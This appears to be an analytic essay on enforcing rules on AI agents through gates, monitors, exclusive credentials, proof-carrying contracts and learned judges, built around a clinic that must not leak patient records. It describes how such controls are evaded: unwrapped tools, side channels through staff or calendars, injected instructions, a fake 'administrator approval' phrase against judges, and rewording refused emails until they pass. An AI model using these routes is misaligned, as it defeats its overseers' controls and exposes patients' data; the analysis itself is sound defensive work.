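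With Agent Control, a programmer adds a one-line marker called a decorator above each function to be checked. When the function runs, the decorator checks the rules on a server or in a local copy. If the result is "deny", Galileo's library raises an error in the agent's program before the action proceeds. Sheth says that developers choose where to put these hooks and policy teams choose what the hooks enforce. Galileo's *Initialize and configure Agent Control* tells developers to wrap their model and tool calls. An unwrapped function is ungoverned, as Dobrin and Chmiel say.

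They are less fair about the deleted table, which they use to illustrate the weakness of in-process checks like Galileo's. The check that failed was the customer's own line of code, and Sheth told the story to explain why customers needed Agent Control. But the comparison has some basis, because a decorator on one database tool would also fail to check calls to a second tool that lacked one.

Microsoft's toolkit is harder to classify because it can run either inside the agent's process or outside it. Microsoft (2026) says that the toolkit adds governance "in the same process" as the agent, and Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Agent Service Integration* presents the lack of any external service as a convenience. However, Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Deployment* puts the toolkit in a separate container beside the agent's, and agentgateway (2026) shows how to enforce the toolkit's rules at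 its proxy for agents' traffic. Dobrin and Chmiel's "in-process" label therefore describes a common way of using the toolkit but not the others.

Running the toolkit in a separate container does not make it the only path to an effect either. Microsoft's sample configuration gives the agent the address of the governance container but contains no rule that forces the agent's traffic through it. The agent can't overwrite the check, but it can still act without calling it.

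Microsoft acknowledges these limits, describing the toolkit as application-layer middleware rather than operating-system or hardware isolation, and recommends containers and network rules to catch escape attempts. The toolkit denies an action if an error occurs while it evaluates the policy. But if nobody has loaded a policy, it allows everything, and a dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". This would fail Dobrin and Chmiel's start-up requirement. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can bypass rules that refer to tools by name. Microsoft's remedy for both problems is a strict mode that blocks whatever the rules don't explicitly allow.

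The Authorization Fabric, published on a Microsoft community blog, is a pattern that builders can copy. It makes its decisions at a protected network address outside the agent. According to the post, every agent "calls this fabric before tool execution". Dobrin and Chmiel object that the agent's side makes this call and must then honour the answer. The post tells builders to leave no path around the call, but Dobrin and Chmiel dismiss this as an instruction rather than a guarantee.

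Their own kernel depends on much the same instruction. Its build checklist and start-up rule automate part of the work, which is an advantage over a warning in a blog post, but neither would detect the mailbox password.

Dobrin and Chmiel also claim that, to their knowledge, theirs is the only shipped system in which the agent has no choice about invoking the control. This seems too strong, because a network proxy can block traffic without the agent invoking it. Google Cloud argues for moving enforcement from the application to the infrastructure, using the Envoy proxy. Aviatrix says its *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* turns an agent's policy file into firewall rules, so that an agent that ignores its policy still can't reach a forbidden tool. These are vendors' descriptions, and the controls they describe also work only if the traffic has no other way out.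 Dobrin and Chmiel may still be right that nobody else combines all four properties with a machine-checked proof.

### What a check gains from being inside

A good reason to put checks inside the agent's program is that more information is available there. Sheth argues that gateways can filter what enters and leaves an agent but cannot detect which tool it selected, what arguments it passed or what the database returned.

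Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a token for posting to Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is harmless, but the same token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control checks only whether the token permits the call. Microsoft's newer policy layer, the Agent Control Specification, can run checks at eight points from session start to session end, including before and after each model call and tool call. For each check, the program that hosts the agent supplies a "snapshot" that can include earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data.

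A check inside the program can also correct an action instead of refusing it. In an example from Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, an agent drafts an email containing a full account number and an exact balance. The check returns guidance to mask the number and round the amounts, and the agent redrafts the email. Another check then examines the call that sends it.

The clinic would benefit from this. Suppose the agent describes the patient's knee in the body of an email, with no attachment. A gateway at the mail server could not determine where the text came from, but a check inside the program could detect that the agent had opened the patient's record a minute earlier.

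Sheth's criticism applies to some gateways more than others, though. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes the toolkit as a layer between the agent's client software and its tool servers. The toolkit receives the name and arguments of each tool call and inspects the server's response. Such a layer has no access to the agent's activity between calls.

Information from inside the program is also only as reliable as the program. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* leaves the host to submit the snapshot and enforce the verdict. If a compromised host doesn't report that the agent opened the record, the policy will be correctly applied to an incomplete history. AI Agent Assembly, a small open-source project, treats its in-process checks as advisory because an agent can skip them, even though they have the richest context.

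A sensible design would therefore use both checks inside the program, to catch mistakes early, and a gate outside it, to make the final decision. Dobrin and Chmiel propose a similar design, in which their kernel would run Galileo's content checks at its own gate, but nobody has built the connection yet. Where possible, the outer gate should get its facts from a source the agent can't alter. For example, the clinic's records system could report which files the agent has opened.

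### Giving the credentials to one component

The clinic can also secure Premise 1 at the mail server. It changes the mailbox password and gives the new one only to its mail gateway, which sends a message only after the kernel has allowed it. The agent can still write its script and connect to the server, but the server will reject the login.

This makes the clinic's task more manageable, because it only has to find every copy of one credential instead of foreseeing every script or tool the agent might use to send mail from the clinic's account. If the agent tries a route the clinic overlooked, the login fails and nothing is disclosed.

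Wu and colleagues work out a stricter version, in which permission covers one exact action and works once. Applied to the referral, it would run as follows:

1. The agent submits the finished email, with its recipient, text and attachment.
2. The kernel checks it against the policy and the required evidence, such as the patient's consent.
3. If the answer is yes, an issuer may create a grant for that email alone.
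4. Before sending, the gateway redeems the grant, which includes checking that the conditions still hold.
5. Redemption uses up the grant, so nobody can use it again.

A grant can also expire, or the clinic can revoke it. If the patient withdraws consent after the first check but before the email is sent, the redemption check should stop the email. If someone swaps the attachment, the email no longer matches its grant.

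Wu and colleagues built a small demonstration for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, the demonstration made 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. It held the grants in one program's memory and used test effects, so the result shows that the rules can be implemented, which is all Wu and colleagues claim. They say stronger guarantees require that the action be impossible without the grant, that the component that acts carry out exactly what the kernel approved, and that the operator exclude or separately govern every other route.

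Parts of this approach are already available. Microsoft's *Installation guide* for its Entra agent-identity software describes a companion container that obtains and manages access tokens, which keeps sensitive credentials out of the application's code. hoop.dev's *A guide to in-transit data governance in tool-using agents* describes the company's gateway, which issues short-lived credentials so that the agent never holds a long-term secret. These measures limit the damage from a stolen secret. They don't give the gate exclusive control if the agent can get a working token whenever it asks, because the agent could use the token to send the referral directly before it expires.

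Dobrin and Chmiel raise the same concern about a draft internet standard that would authorise agents' actions through OAuth, a widely used system for delegating access. The agent would be the OAuth client, so it would hold the credential for its own actions and decide when to use it.

Exclusive credentials also have gaps. An old copy of the password may survive in a script or a backup. If the agent reads the inbox that receives password-reset messages, it may be able to get a new password. The gateway also becomes a more attractive target, and if it fails, the clinic can't send any mail.

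Some effects don't require a credential. For example, the agent could paste the patient's record into a public web form. To block such effects, the clinic needs a network boundary that limits which addresses the agent can reach. *Network boundary for AI agents using NGINX and OpenTelemetry* (2026), from the open-source software foundation CNCF, describes one built around a proxy. It also warns that restricting where an agent can communicate doesn't make its decisions safe, and that the proxy is one more component to secure.

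### People and other systems

Even on a sealed network, an agent can act through the people who read what it writes. Suppose the agent can no longer email the patient record, so it sends the receptionist an internal message: "The physiotherapist is waiting for this file. Could you forward it?" The kernel allows the message because it contains no patient record and stays inside the clinic. The receptionist, who is busy, forwards the file from her own account.

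Every action by the agent passed the gate, and the record still left without consent. The agent may not have intended to deceive anyone. Filtering its messages for such requests would be hard because asking a colleague to send a file is normal office work. Requiring human approval doesn't remove the problem either, since Microsoft's threat model lists unsafe decisions by approvers under time pressure among the remaining risks.

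Other software can complete an action in much the same way. The agent might add a note about the knee to a calendar entry, which the kernel allows because the calendar belongs to the clinic. If the calendar automatically emails its entries to everyone invited, including the physiotherapist, it discloses the note. Microsoft's threat model includes outside tools that behave unsafely within their permitted scope. With several agents, one agent's permitted action may weaken the controls on another. Dobrin and Chmiel say this problem requires a separate analysis.

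The clinic can deal with some of these cases by moving the gate. If the rule is that no patient record may leave the clinic without consent, the natural place for the gate is on all outgoing mail, whoever or whatever sends it. The receptionist's message and the calendar's invitation would then go through the same check as the agent's email. The drawbacks are that the kernel would have to examine the whole staff's correspondence and would sometimes block a doctor who is in a hurry.

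It would still not cover a receptionist who reads the record out over the phone. Complete mediation is always relative to a list of effects, and the clinic has to write that list down before anyone can test Premise 1. An engineer could verify that no patient record leaves through the clinic's mail server without a check, but no gate on the agent's actions can establish the much broader claim that the agent cannot cause a disclosure.

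## Which rules a gate can enforce

Premise 2 is that the gate can determine whether an action breaks the written rule while the action waits, based only on what has happened so far. The gate cannot enforce some rules because of their form, since a violation never shows at any particular moment. Other rules have a suitable form but depend on facthat the gate may get wrong, such as whether a paragraph about a knee discloses a medical record.

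### Runs and safety properties

A run is the sequence of actions a system takes, and it may end or go on forever. A prefix of a run is its first few actions. For now, a rule is a set P of permitted runs.

A safety property is a rule whose every violation is complete at some finite point:

*For every run σ outside P, there is a number n such that every run beginning with the first n actions of σ is also outside P.*

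The clinic's consent rule fits this definition. Once the agent has sent the patient's record to the physiotherapist without consent, nothing it does can make the run compliant. "Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with danger, since "never send email on a Sunday" is a safety property too.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

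- The monitor sees only the run in progress, so each run must satisfy or break the rule by itself, without comparison to other runs.
- The monitor cannot see the future. If it tolerates a violation in the hope that a later step will repair it, the program may stop before that step.
- The monitor has to step in after a finite number of actions, so every violation must show by then.

Such a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. It can always enforce a stricter rule than the one its owner wants, but it will then halt some harmless runs or, in the extreme case, every run.

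### The consent rule as an automaton

Schneider represents these rules as automata. An automaton has a current state, changes state as actions arrive, and rejects an action for which it has no move. One of Schneider's examples has two states and forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A version for the clinic needs three states for each patient:

| Current state | Agent opens the record | Clinic registers consent | Agent emails an outside address |
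|---|---|---|---|
| A: record unopened, no consent | Go to B | Go to C | Allow, stay in A |
| B: record opened, no consent | Stay in B | Go to C | Refuse |
| C: consent on file | Stay in C | Stay in C | Allow, stay in C |

Suppose the agent emails the physiotherapist to ask about free appointments. The automaton starts in A and stays there after this email. It moves to B when the agent opens the record and to C when the receptionist registers the patient's consent. It then allows the agent to send the referral.

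In a second run, the agent opens the record and tries to send the referral at once, but the receptionist doesn't register consent until that afternoon. The automaton is in B when the referral arrives, so it refuses. It can do this without waiting to see whether consent is given later, because later consent would not undo the disclosure. The agent can try again once consent is registered and the automaton is in C.

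If patients can withdraw consent, the automaton needs a fourth state to track whether the agent opened the record while consent was valid.

This automaton is stricter than the clinic's rule because in state B it blocks every outside email, even one that only gives the clinic's opening hours. It tracks whether the agent has opened the record because the records system can report that exactly. To let harmless emails through, the gate would have to classify each email by its content.

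Basin (2012) classes access rules that depend on history as safety properties, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) have built a gate, *VIGIL*, that applies such rules to agents' tool calls. In their main example, an agent processes video from a car's camera, estimating the camera's motion to separate moving objects from the background. The rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before another tool uses it. The agent skips this step, yet every call looks correct by itself and the final output passes its format check. VIGIL checks each pending call against the whole history and blocks the one that uses the unvalidated estimate.

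Li and colleagues report that, on 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. VIGIL uses a logic solver to check whether the recorded events satisfy the rule, but it first has to compile the rule from ordinary language and reconstruct the events from raw tool calls. The solver would not correct mistakes made in either step.

### Holding back and adding actions

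A more powerful monitor can hold an action back or insert one of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, call this model an edit automaton. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent. Without transparency, a monitor that blocked everything would usually count as a success.

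Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any reasonable rule in a class that contains all safety properties and some other rules, including ones that an endless run may break for a while as long as it keeps returning to compliance. The rule must be reasonable because no monitor can enforce, for example, a rule that every run violates, even one in which nothing happens.

For instance, the clinic might require the agent to follow every referral with a note in the patient's file. This is not a safety property, because the agent could still write a missing note later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding each referral until the agent writes the note, then releasing both, so a referral without a note is never sent.

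The trick works only if the agent can continue without the result of the held action. If the note has to include the appointment time, the agent can't write it until the physiotherapist replies, and the physiotherapist can't reply to an email that the monitor is still holding. The clinic could instead require a note *before* each referral, which is a safety property and needs only an ordinary gate. Some enforcers do need to insert actions, such as the care robot's, which has to call a nurse.

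### An exact boundary for agents

Schneider's monitor halts the program, but an agent usually continues after a refusal. An agent's actions are also often irreversible and can carry any amount of data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out what a gate can do under these conditions. Ray's gate may allow, block or replace an action before it takes effect, and must be both sound and transparent.

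The main theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this email contain a patient record?" It also assumes that blocking an action has no effects of its own, such as delays or retries. Under those assumptions, a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate has enough memory and computing machinery to recognise which prefixes of a run are still acceptable.

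The conditions are sufficient because the gate can run the rule's automaton and refuse any action that would break the rule. The rule must be a safety property because otherwise some endless run breaks it even though every prefix of that run also begins a compliant run. A transparent gate has to allow each action in turn, since the run might still turn out to be compliant, and so it lets the whole violation through.

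Ray also proves that replacing actions or using randomness does not expand the set of rules a gate can enforce. Replacing actions can still make mistakes less harmful. For example, wrongly stripping an attachment from an email harms the clinic less than wrongly blocking the email.

Ray also proves that no program can always tell, before a rule is used, whether it will ever refuse anything if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. This can always be checked in a more limited language whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits. That language can still express rules that cap payments to each recipient, require login before access, or ban sending messages after a user revokes permission. This is a reason to prefer a limited policy language, even though a richer one can express more.

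### Promises, secrets, hidden facts and distant harm

"Always inform the patient in the end" is a liveness property, a rule that any finite run can still go on to satisfy. The agent might still write tomorrow, however long the patient has waited. If an obligation depends on a later step, VIGIL checks it only when the run ends, which is too late to block anything.

The clinic can add a deadline, such as seven days. Schneider discusses the same change for a rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever, which becomes a safety property once it includes a maximum waiting time. With a deadline, the gate can detect the violation but can't prevent it, because on the seventh day there is no action to refuse. Ray credits Basin and colleagues with separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, and the passage of time belongs to the second group. To meet the deadline,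 some component must itself write to the patient.

A gate cannot enforce secrecy either, but for a different reason. Suppose outsiders must not be able to learn from the agent's emails whether a patient has diabetes. If a patient has diabetes, the agent tells a pharmacy that the patient will call on Tuesday, and if not, it says Friday. Each email is innocuous by itself. The leak is the difference between what the agent wrote and what it would have written if the diagnosis had been different, and a single run shows only what it wrote. Schneider notes that monitors said to stop such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after reading a file.

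Some rules against discrimination have the same form. Whether the agent gave a patient a later appointment because of her ethnicity depends on what it would have offered her if her ethnicity were different. A gate that examines one booking cannot compare many cases, as an auditor can afterwards.

A rule may have the right form and still be unenforceable because it depends on a fact the gate cannot observe. For example, the clinic may want to release records only if the patient *understood* the consent form, but no register holds that fact. The clinic could ask a nurse to tick a box after explaining the form, but the gate would then check only that the box was ticked. The agent's own behaviour can also be hidden. VIGIL monitors tool calls, so it cannot observe a computation inside an opaque script.

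Rules about distant consequences are hard to classify. "No referral may injure the patient" looks like a safety property, because an injury happens at a definite time and later events can't undo it. But the injury may come from an unsuitable exercise three months after the referral. The gate's last chance to prevent it is at the referral, when it can only forecast the injury. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the example of a self-driving car: calling a crash unsafe is easy, but listing every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to one is much harder.

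### Making the agent supply the proof

Ciliberto and colleagues propose leaving that reasoning to the agent. Their scheme applies proof-carrying code to single actions. The agent must attach a formal proof to each tool call, and a component called the Airlock runs the call only after checking that the proof is correct.

The parties first agree on a contract, whose clauses C must hold at all times. Each tool comes with a model of every state it might produce, including changes that other people or systems might cause while it runs. The agent sees only part of the current state, called its view. When it proposes a call, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove:

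*For every state that matches the agent's view and satisfies C, the tool's model covers the call, and every state that the call might produce also satisfies C.*

The agent therefore can't choose an easier statement to prove. Knowing less doesn't help it either, because the proof must cover every possibility consistent with what the agent sees. In the full version, the proof must also allow for changes between when the agent looks and when the call runs.

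In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip and a visa for a family. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for each hotel. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that has no rating, but the call fails because the statement the agent would have to prove is false. A malicious email then tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the call to send it also fails. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

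The Airlock's main advantage over an ordinary policy engine is that it can enforce a wider range of rules. An ordinary engine must determine whether each action complies, so its rules must be simple enough to decide on the spot. The Airlock only checks a finished proof, so a clause can be any precise statement, including one that no general procedure can decide. The contract can also set a total budget without a separate limit for each payment. The agent can then choose the amounts and their order, provided it proves that each payment, including fees, fits within the budget.

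This is consistent with Ray's theorem, which requires a transparent gate to recognise acceptable prefixes by itself. The Airlock isn't transparent, since it refuses a harmless action whenever the agent fails to find a proof in time. Its clauses are still safety properties because they must hold at every moment. To handle deadlines, the Airlock runs its own control routine between the agent's calls, which a simple gate can't do. This routine can end the contract and refund the client's deposit before time runs out.

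Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract for any agent, even a hostile one, and they have checked proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock runs as specified, the control routine respects the clauses, and the tools' models include everything that can happen. They also require isolation (Premise 1) so that the last assumption doesn't depend on the agent.

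Two further assumptions connect the records to the world. The first, called fidelity, is that the records describe the world correctly. If a hotel charges a fee that the payment records miss, the family may exceed its budget while every proof remains valid. The second, adequacy, is that complying with the clauses gives the parties the protection they wanted. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could then prove that it had complied with every clause, even though the family couldn't use the trip it booked.

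A proof would add little to the clinic's consent rule, because checking the register is already easy. Proofs would be more useful for rules about budgets or schedules, where many combinations of actions are acceptable. Whether agents can find such proofs quickly and with little computation is still unknown. Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to future work, and say it should report completed tasks and rejected calls as well as violations, so that a system can't succeed by refusing everything.

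The hotel ratings also show how a fallible judgment can enter a formally proved system. They come from an "expert", here an AI model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict the parties agree to accept as true. The proof establishes only that the recorded rating is at least 7. That rating may still be too high, for instance because the hotel's owner wrote the description to impress the model.

### When the gate relies on a learned judge

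A gate that uses a learned model to recognise patient records has the same weakness. Even if it acts correctly on every classification, it enforces the model's classifications rather than the rule.

If the judge misses 1% of prohibited emails, it will let through about 10 out of 1,000 prohibited attempts. If β is the miss rate and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of H prohibited attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a 1% miss rate, that chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100, and nearly 100% after 1,000.

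Most of an honest agent's emails are harmless. If only 1 in 100 is prohibited, the chance of at least one disclosure in 1,000 emails falls to about 10%. But this estimate optimistically assumes that the judge's errors are independent. An agent that rewords a refused email until it passes is searching for the judge's mistakes, and a judge that overlooks medical details in ordinary prose may miss the same kind of disclosure every time.

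The clinic can make the judge stricter, but the judge will then block more harmless emails. Aegis's uncertainty threshold presumably involves the same tradeoff. Ray shows that for any given information there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks at each miss rate, and that combining several judges can't beat this limit if they all use the same information, though extra information can.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were legitimate tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. After calibration, Google's Gemma-2-9B model missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. None of the other judges was clearly better than Gemma at telling the two groups apart.

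This test was unusually hard because the judges were given only an instruction, without the tool call or the preceding context. On a set of 60 tool calls that Ray compiled, a larger model missed 3.8% of violations and blocked 4% of harmless calls. That set is too small to predict how a judge would perform at a clinic, but the difference between the two results suggests that error rates depend heavily on what information the judge is given and which cases it classifies.

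Another test kept the tool call the same and changed only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in almost all of 123 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in most pairs, so supplying context helps only if the judge can use it.

Ray also describes a way to certify a judge. To keep the chance of any violation in a run of H steps below δ, the operator uses known violations to set a threshold at which the judge misses no more than δ/H of violations on average. The guarantee holds only if the known violations are statistically interchangeable with those that reach the gate later. Meeting it can also require blocking everything, as it did for all 23 judges with a 5% target, because there were too few examples to justify a looser threshold.

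An attacker can make later violations unlike the known ones. Ray added a short phrase to the text that the judges saw, claiming prior approval from an administrator, but left the underlying request unchanged. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Ray's certificate can allow for such attacks only if someone has established how much damage the worst one could do. Testing attacks can't establish this, because an untested phrase may do more damage.

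Refusals also change what the agent does next. Ray proves that we can't generally predict how an agent will behave behind a gate from logs of it running without one, even if a judge has scored every action. Two agents may have identical logs without a gate, yet after a first refusal one stops and the other proposes a new violation.

Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate. With a 3-billion-parameter model as its judge, the gate reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gate blocked only 12% of calls, but successful attacks fell only to 3.2%, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

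In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as proof that a gate can cause attacks to succeed by changing what the agent does, although variation between runs might explain some of them. The clinic would therefore have to test its judge with the gate on and the agent free to respond to refusals.

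## Turning ethical norms into rules a machine can check

Even a judge that never misclassified an email would enforce only the written rule. Premise 3 is that this rule captures the norm people wanted to uphold. For the clinic, the norm is "respect patients' privacy", and the rule is that no patient record may leave the clinic without recorded consent. The clinic has to make several decisions to turn the norm into the rule, and each leaves something out.

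### From "respect patients' privacy" to code

The clinic would start by asking people what worries them. One patient doesn't want her employer to learn about her depression. Another is afraid that his neighbour, who works at the front desk, will read his file. A doctor worries that privacy rules will delay urgent treatment. The clinic can act only on concerns that people raise, and patients with the most to hide may be especially reluctant to explain theirs.

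Next, the clinic turns a concern into a trigger and a response: if the agent is about to email a patient's record to an outside address, block the email. This helps keep the record from the employer but not from the neighbour, who can read the file without sending it anywhere. The rule also treats privacy as only a matter of where files go, although a patient may mind just as much if staff discuss her condition where people in the waiting room can hear.

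Blocking every such email would stop referrals, so the clinic adds exceptions, such as "unless the patient has consented". A doctor can weigh how sensitive the information is against how badly the recipient needs it, but an exception either applies or doesn't, and somebody has to set its terms in advance for all patients.

The conditions must then become predicates, which are yes-or-no statements that software can evaluate. "A patient's record" might mean any file exported from the records system, "outside" might mean any address without the clinic's domain name, and "has consented" might mean that the consent register contains an entry. De Sanctis and colleagues had to make similar choices for their care robot. One of its rules depends on whether a room is too warm, which their code defines as 26°C or above. Software can check that easily, but some patients will already be uncomfortable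 at 24°C.

Turning the rule into code should not lose any more of the norm's meaning, but small differences in wording matter when information is missing. "Block the email if the patient has refused consent" and "block the email unless the patient has given consent" give the same result for every patient who has answered. If nobody has asked the patient, the first rule allows the record to be sent and the second blocks it.

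The finished rule can wrongly block an action or wrongly allow one. If the patient with the bad knee asks the agent to send her own record to her private email address, the kernel refuses because the address is outside the clinic and she has never signed a consent form. She can't get her record this way, even though the rule was meant to protect her control over her information.

She then signs a form agreeing to the physiotherapy referral, and the agent attaches her full record, which includes treatment for depression ten years ago. If the register shows only that she agreed to the referral, the kernel lets the agent send the whole record.

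The clinic could fix the first problem by adding an exception for a patient's own verified address, and the second by recording consent separately for each type of information. Both fixes need new predicates, and staff would have to collect the facts those predicates check.

### SLEEC rules and the care robot

De Sanctis and colleagues turn ethical norms into rules using a method that Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2022. It produces SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Its users list the ethical principles that matter for a system, match them to the system's capabilities, and write a default rule for each match. They then discuss the rules with experts and stakeholders, adding exceptions until nobody raises a new concern or conflict.

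In this form, the clinic's rule might read:

```
IF the agent proposes to email a patient's record to an outside address
THEN hold the email AND ask the patient for consent
UNLESS the patient has consented to this disclosure
  IN WHICH CASE send the email
UNLESS the patient has since withdrawn consent
  IN WHICH CASE block the email AND tell the sender why
```

Later exceptions take priority over earlier ones. De Sanctis and colleagues also allow rules that apply only at certain times, such as mealtimes, and responses that have deadlines. For example, the robot should gently wake a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes or else alert a nurse.

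The rule set includes two different rules based on privacy. If a patient cares about privacy, the robot closes the door before a training session. If someone asks for a patient's medical data, the robot shares it unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking lacks authorisation. In either case, the robot refuses and explains why.

The order of exceptions can change what a rule does in ways that a reader might not expect. When a patient stops exercising, the robot's default is to wait a minute and show the next exercise. The rule then has three exceptions:

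1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In the published translation into code, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. The third exception, which a nurse would probably take to cover any patient in pain, therefore doesn't apply to a patient who completes every repetition but hurts a shoulder doing so. That patient gets the next exercise a minute later.

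De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt sessions unnecessarily. They say the robot's ordinary control software should deal with severe physical problems. That may be reasonable engineering, but it means the ethical rule alone does not protect the injured patient.

They describe the robot's circumstances with an "ethics state space", which includes only the facts that matter for its ethical principles. It has three regions:

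- In the ethics-respectful region, no rule is triggered.
- In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule is triggered, and carrying out its response brings the robot back to the respectful region.
- In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. This can happen because the robot has no rules, because the rules omit something, or because the robot fails to carry out a response.

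The labels are a little odd, since a patient who is ready to exercise triggers the rule about greeting them and so puts the robot in a "critical" state. More seriously, the enforcer can't detect when a necessary rule is missing, because no rule is triggered and the situation looks the same as a respectful one. De Sanctis and colleagues handle this by assuming that the rule set is complete, which is a large part of Premise 3.

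They tested the enforcer on 750 cases, each with random values for the conditions in the rules. They worked out which responses the rules required in each case, and the enforcer chose them every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. Software simulated the robot's senses in these tests. They tried only the training rule on a real humanoid robot, and that prototype does not yet implement time limits.

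De Sanctis and colleagues measured whether their program follows its nine rules, and they conclude that the system is effective at enforcing ethical principles. A program that followed nine bad rules would have scored just as well, because they didn't measure whether the rules themselves were good.

The evidence about the rules themselves comes from interviews with a convenience sample of four academic experts, all of whom had published on SLEEC. The experts found the rules generally correct and suggested improvements, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. The validation did not include interviews with patients or nurses.

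### What policy languages for agents can express

Software agents need rules about tool calls and data. The languages for writing these rules differ mainly in how much of an agent's history a rule can use.

The simplest rules apply to each call by itself. Amazon's Cedar, Open Policy Agent's Rego language and a research system called Progent can all permit or deny a call based on details such as who is asking, which tool the agent requests and what arguments it supplies. AgentSpec, another research system, checks a set of conditions when the agent proposes a particular kind of action, and can then intervene.

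Three newer systems take account of earlier events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action. VIGIL, Li and colleagues' monitor, checks the order of events. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) attaches secrecy labels to data and tracks them as the agent copies the data.

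Here are rules that the clinic might write in each, in paraphrase:

| Language | What a rule can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, Cedar, Rego | The pending call | Allow email only to addresses on the approved list |
| AgentSpec | A triggering action and conditions at that moment | When the agent is about to email an attachment, stop it if the register shows no consent |
| FORGE | Everything that may have influenced the action | Deny an outside email that depends on a patient's record unless consent is on file |
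| VIGIL | The order of actions and the values they share | Allow the agent to send patient *x*'s record only after it has confirmed *x*'s consent |
| Tether | Secrecy labels on data | Allow an upload only if the file's label is "Public" |

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language that computer scientists developed for querying databases. The example in the table would look roughly like this:

```
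Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasRecord(a), not HasConsent(a).
```

The kernel denies action *a* if all three conditions on the right hold. Two further rules would make `HasRecord` true of any event that delivers a patient's record or depends on another event for which `HasRecord` is true. The definition refers to itself, so it can follow a record through any number of steps. It would therefore catch an agent that describes the knee in its own words without attaching the file.

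The drawback is that FORGE treats a model's message as dependent on everything in the conversation so far. So once the agent has opened a record with no consent on file, FORGE would block every outside email, as the clinic's automaton does.

Tether addresses a different weakness of rules about single calls. In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. A rule that covers only the command would treat both uploads the same. Tether gives the report the inventory's "Sensitive" label when the agent copies the inventory, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them.

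A more expressive language helps only with rules that need it. VIGIL had a detection rate of 95.8% on Li and colleagues' labelled runs, compared with 55.6% for Progent and 47.2% for AgentSpec. The gap was smaller on AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation. VIGIL scored 99.3% there, Progent 95.0% and AgentSpec 96.7%. Li and colleagues ran the comparison and built the labelled runs around the kind of rule that VIGIL can express.

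Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, using an agent that already received repeated reminders of the user's request. Adding FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a much simpler and less precise policy, in which a language model reads the request and lists the tools the agent may use, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of tasks.

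FORGE did better with customer-service rules. Palumbo and colleagues translated policies for an airline and a shop, each hundreds of lines long, into Datalog. Enforcing them raised the average success rate across three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline's tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop's, though one model did slightly worse on the airline's tasks. Rules about refunds and baggage seem to translate fairly well, perhaps because the companies had already written them as conditions and responses.

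### Checking a policy before use

The clinic can check the policy for some mistakes, such as conflicting rules, before it governs an agent. For example, the clinic might have a rule to send records to any hospital that reports an emergency, as well as the rule against sending them without consent. When a patient arrives unconscious at another hospital, the first rule requires the clinic to send the records and the second forbids it.

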